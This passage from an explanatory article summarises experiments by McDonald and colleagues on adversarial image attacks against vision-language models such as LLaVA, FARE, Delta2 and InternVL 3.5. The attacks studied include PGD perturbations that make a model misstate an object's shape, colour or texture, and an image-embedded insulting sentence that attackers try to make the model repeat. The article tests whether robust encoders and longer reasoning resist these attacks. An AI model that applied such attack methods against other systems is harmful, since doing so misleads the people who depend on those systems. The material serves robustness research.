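The strongest support comes from InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason, with 20 billion parameters in its language part. McDonald and colleagues had it generate thousands of reasoning tokens per image, with and without a brief robust fine-tuning of its image encoder. Longer reasoning produced significant gains under attack only with the fine-tuned encoder. In one example, an attacked photograph of a weevil, the reasoning from the model with the robust encoder mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times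 and described it as absent, and its answer was wrong.

The example suggests why the encoder matters. Reasoning, like the small model that Wang and Diao attach to a classifier, works from the features the encoder supplies. If the attack has removed the snout from those features, more reasoning can only build on an incorrect description of the image.

### White-box tests and their limits

The Attack-Bard images were made to fool other models. McDonald and colleagues also ran PGD directly on the three LLaVA versions to make each one give a false answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. They scaled up inference by repeating part of the prompt up to five times, and counted the PGD steps needed for a successful attack across four images and the three attributes.

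| Model and budget | Steps with no added text | Steps with five repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16 levels | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16 levels | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA, 64 levels | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64 levels | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64 levels | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16 levels, no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps, with or without the added text. At 64 levels, the repetitions more than doubled the attacker's work against Delta2 but hardly affected the unprotected model. FARE gained mainly at 16 levels, which fits the idea that attacked images must not differ too much from the training data. But with only 12 cases, the standard errors there are about seven steps, nearly as large as the gain.

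The repeated text is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use this as a defence. In the football example, it contained an instruction to trust the text over the image, followed by a statement that the ball was round. A defender would already have to know the answer to write that statement. The experiment is a useful test of whether a model can still follow instructions about an attacked image, but it doesn't measure how well extra computation protects a classifier that has to find the label itself.

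The number of steps also measures the attacker's effort, not whether the attack can succeed. A modern processor can run 63 steps quickly. At a budget of 64 levels, a quarter of the full brightness range, successful attacks on Delta2 made the ball look like a cube, so calling it a cube was partly correct.

Another white-box test used an instruction that didn't reveal the answer. The image contained an insulting sentence, and PGD was used to try to make the model repeat it. McDonald and colleagues told the model to describe only the non-text parts of the image. After 300 steps, this instruction had raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for Delta2, making the model much less likely to repeat the sentence. For FARE the loss hardly changed, at 7.0 and 7.2. The attack succeeded against the unprotected model despite the instruction. These averages come from only two runs each, but the difference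 between the models is large.

Wu and colleagues, cited by McDonald and colleagues, found that extra reasoning can also help attackers when they can see it or when the model acts on its own. Robust training also has a drawback, which is lower accuracy on clean photographs, where Delta2 with reasoning was 72.5% accurate and the unprotected LLaVA with reasoning 82.0%. Based on the Attack-Bard figures, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than a quarter of the images. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend robust training mainly for models in security applications. They leave open whether their results extend to the largest commercial models, which they could not train.
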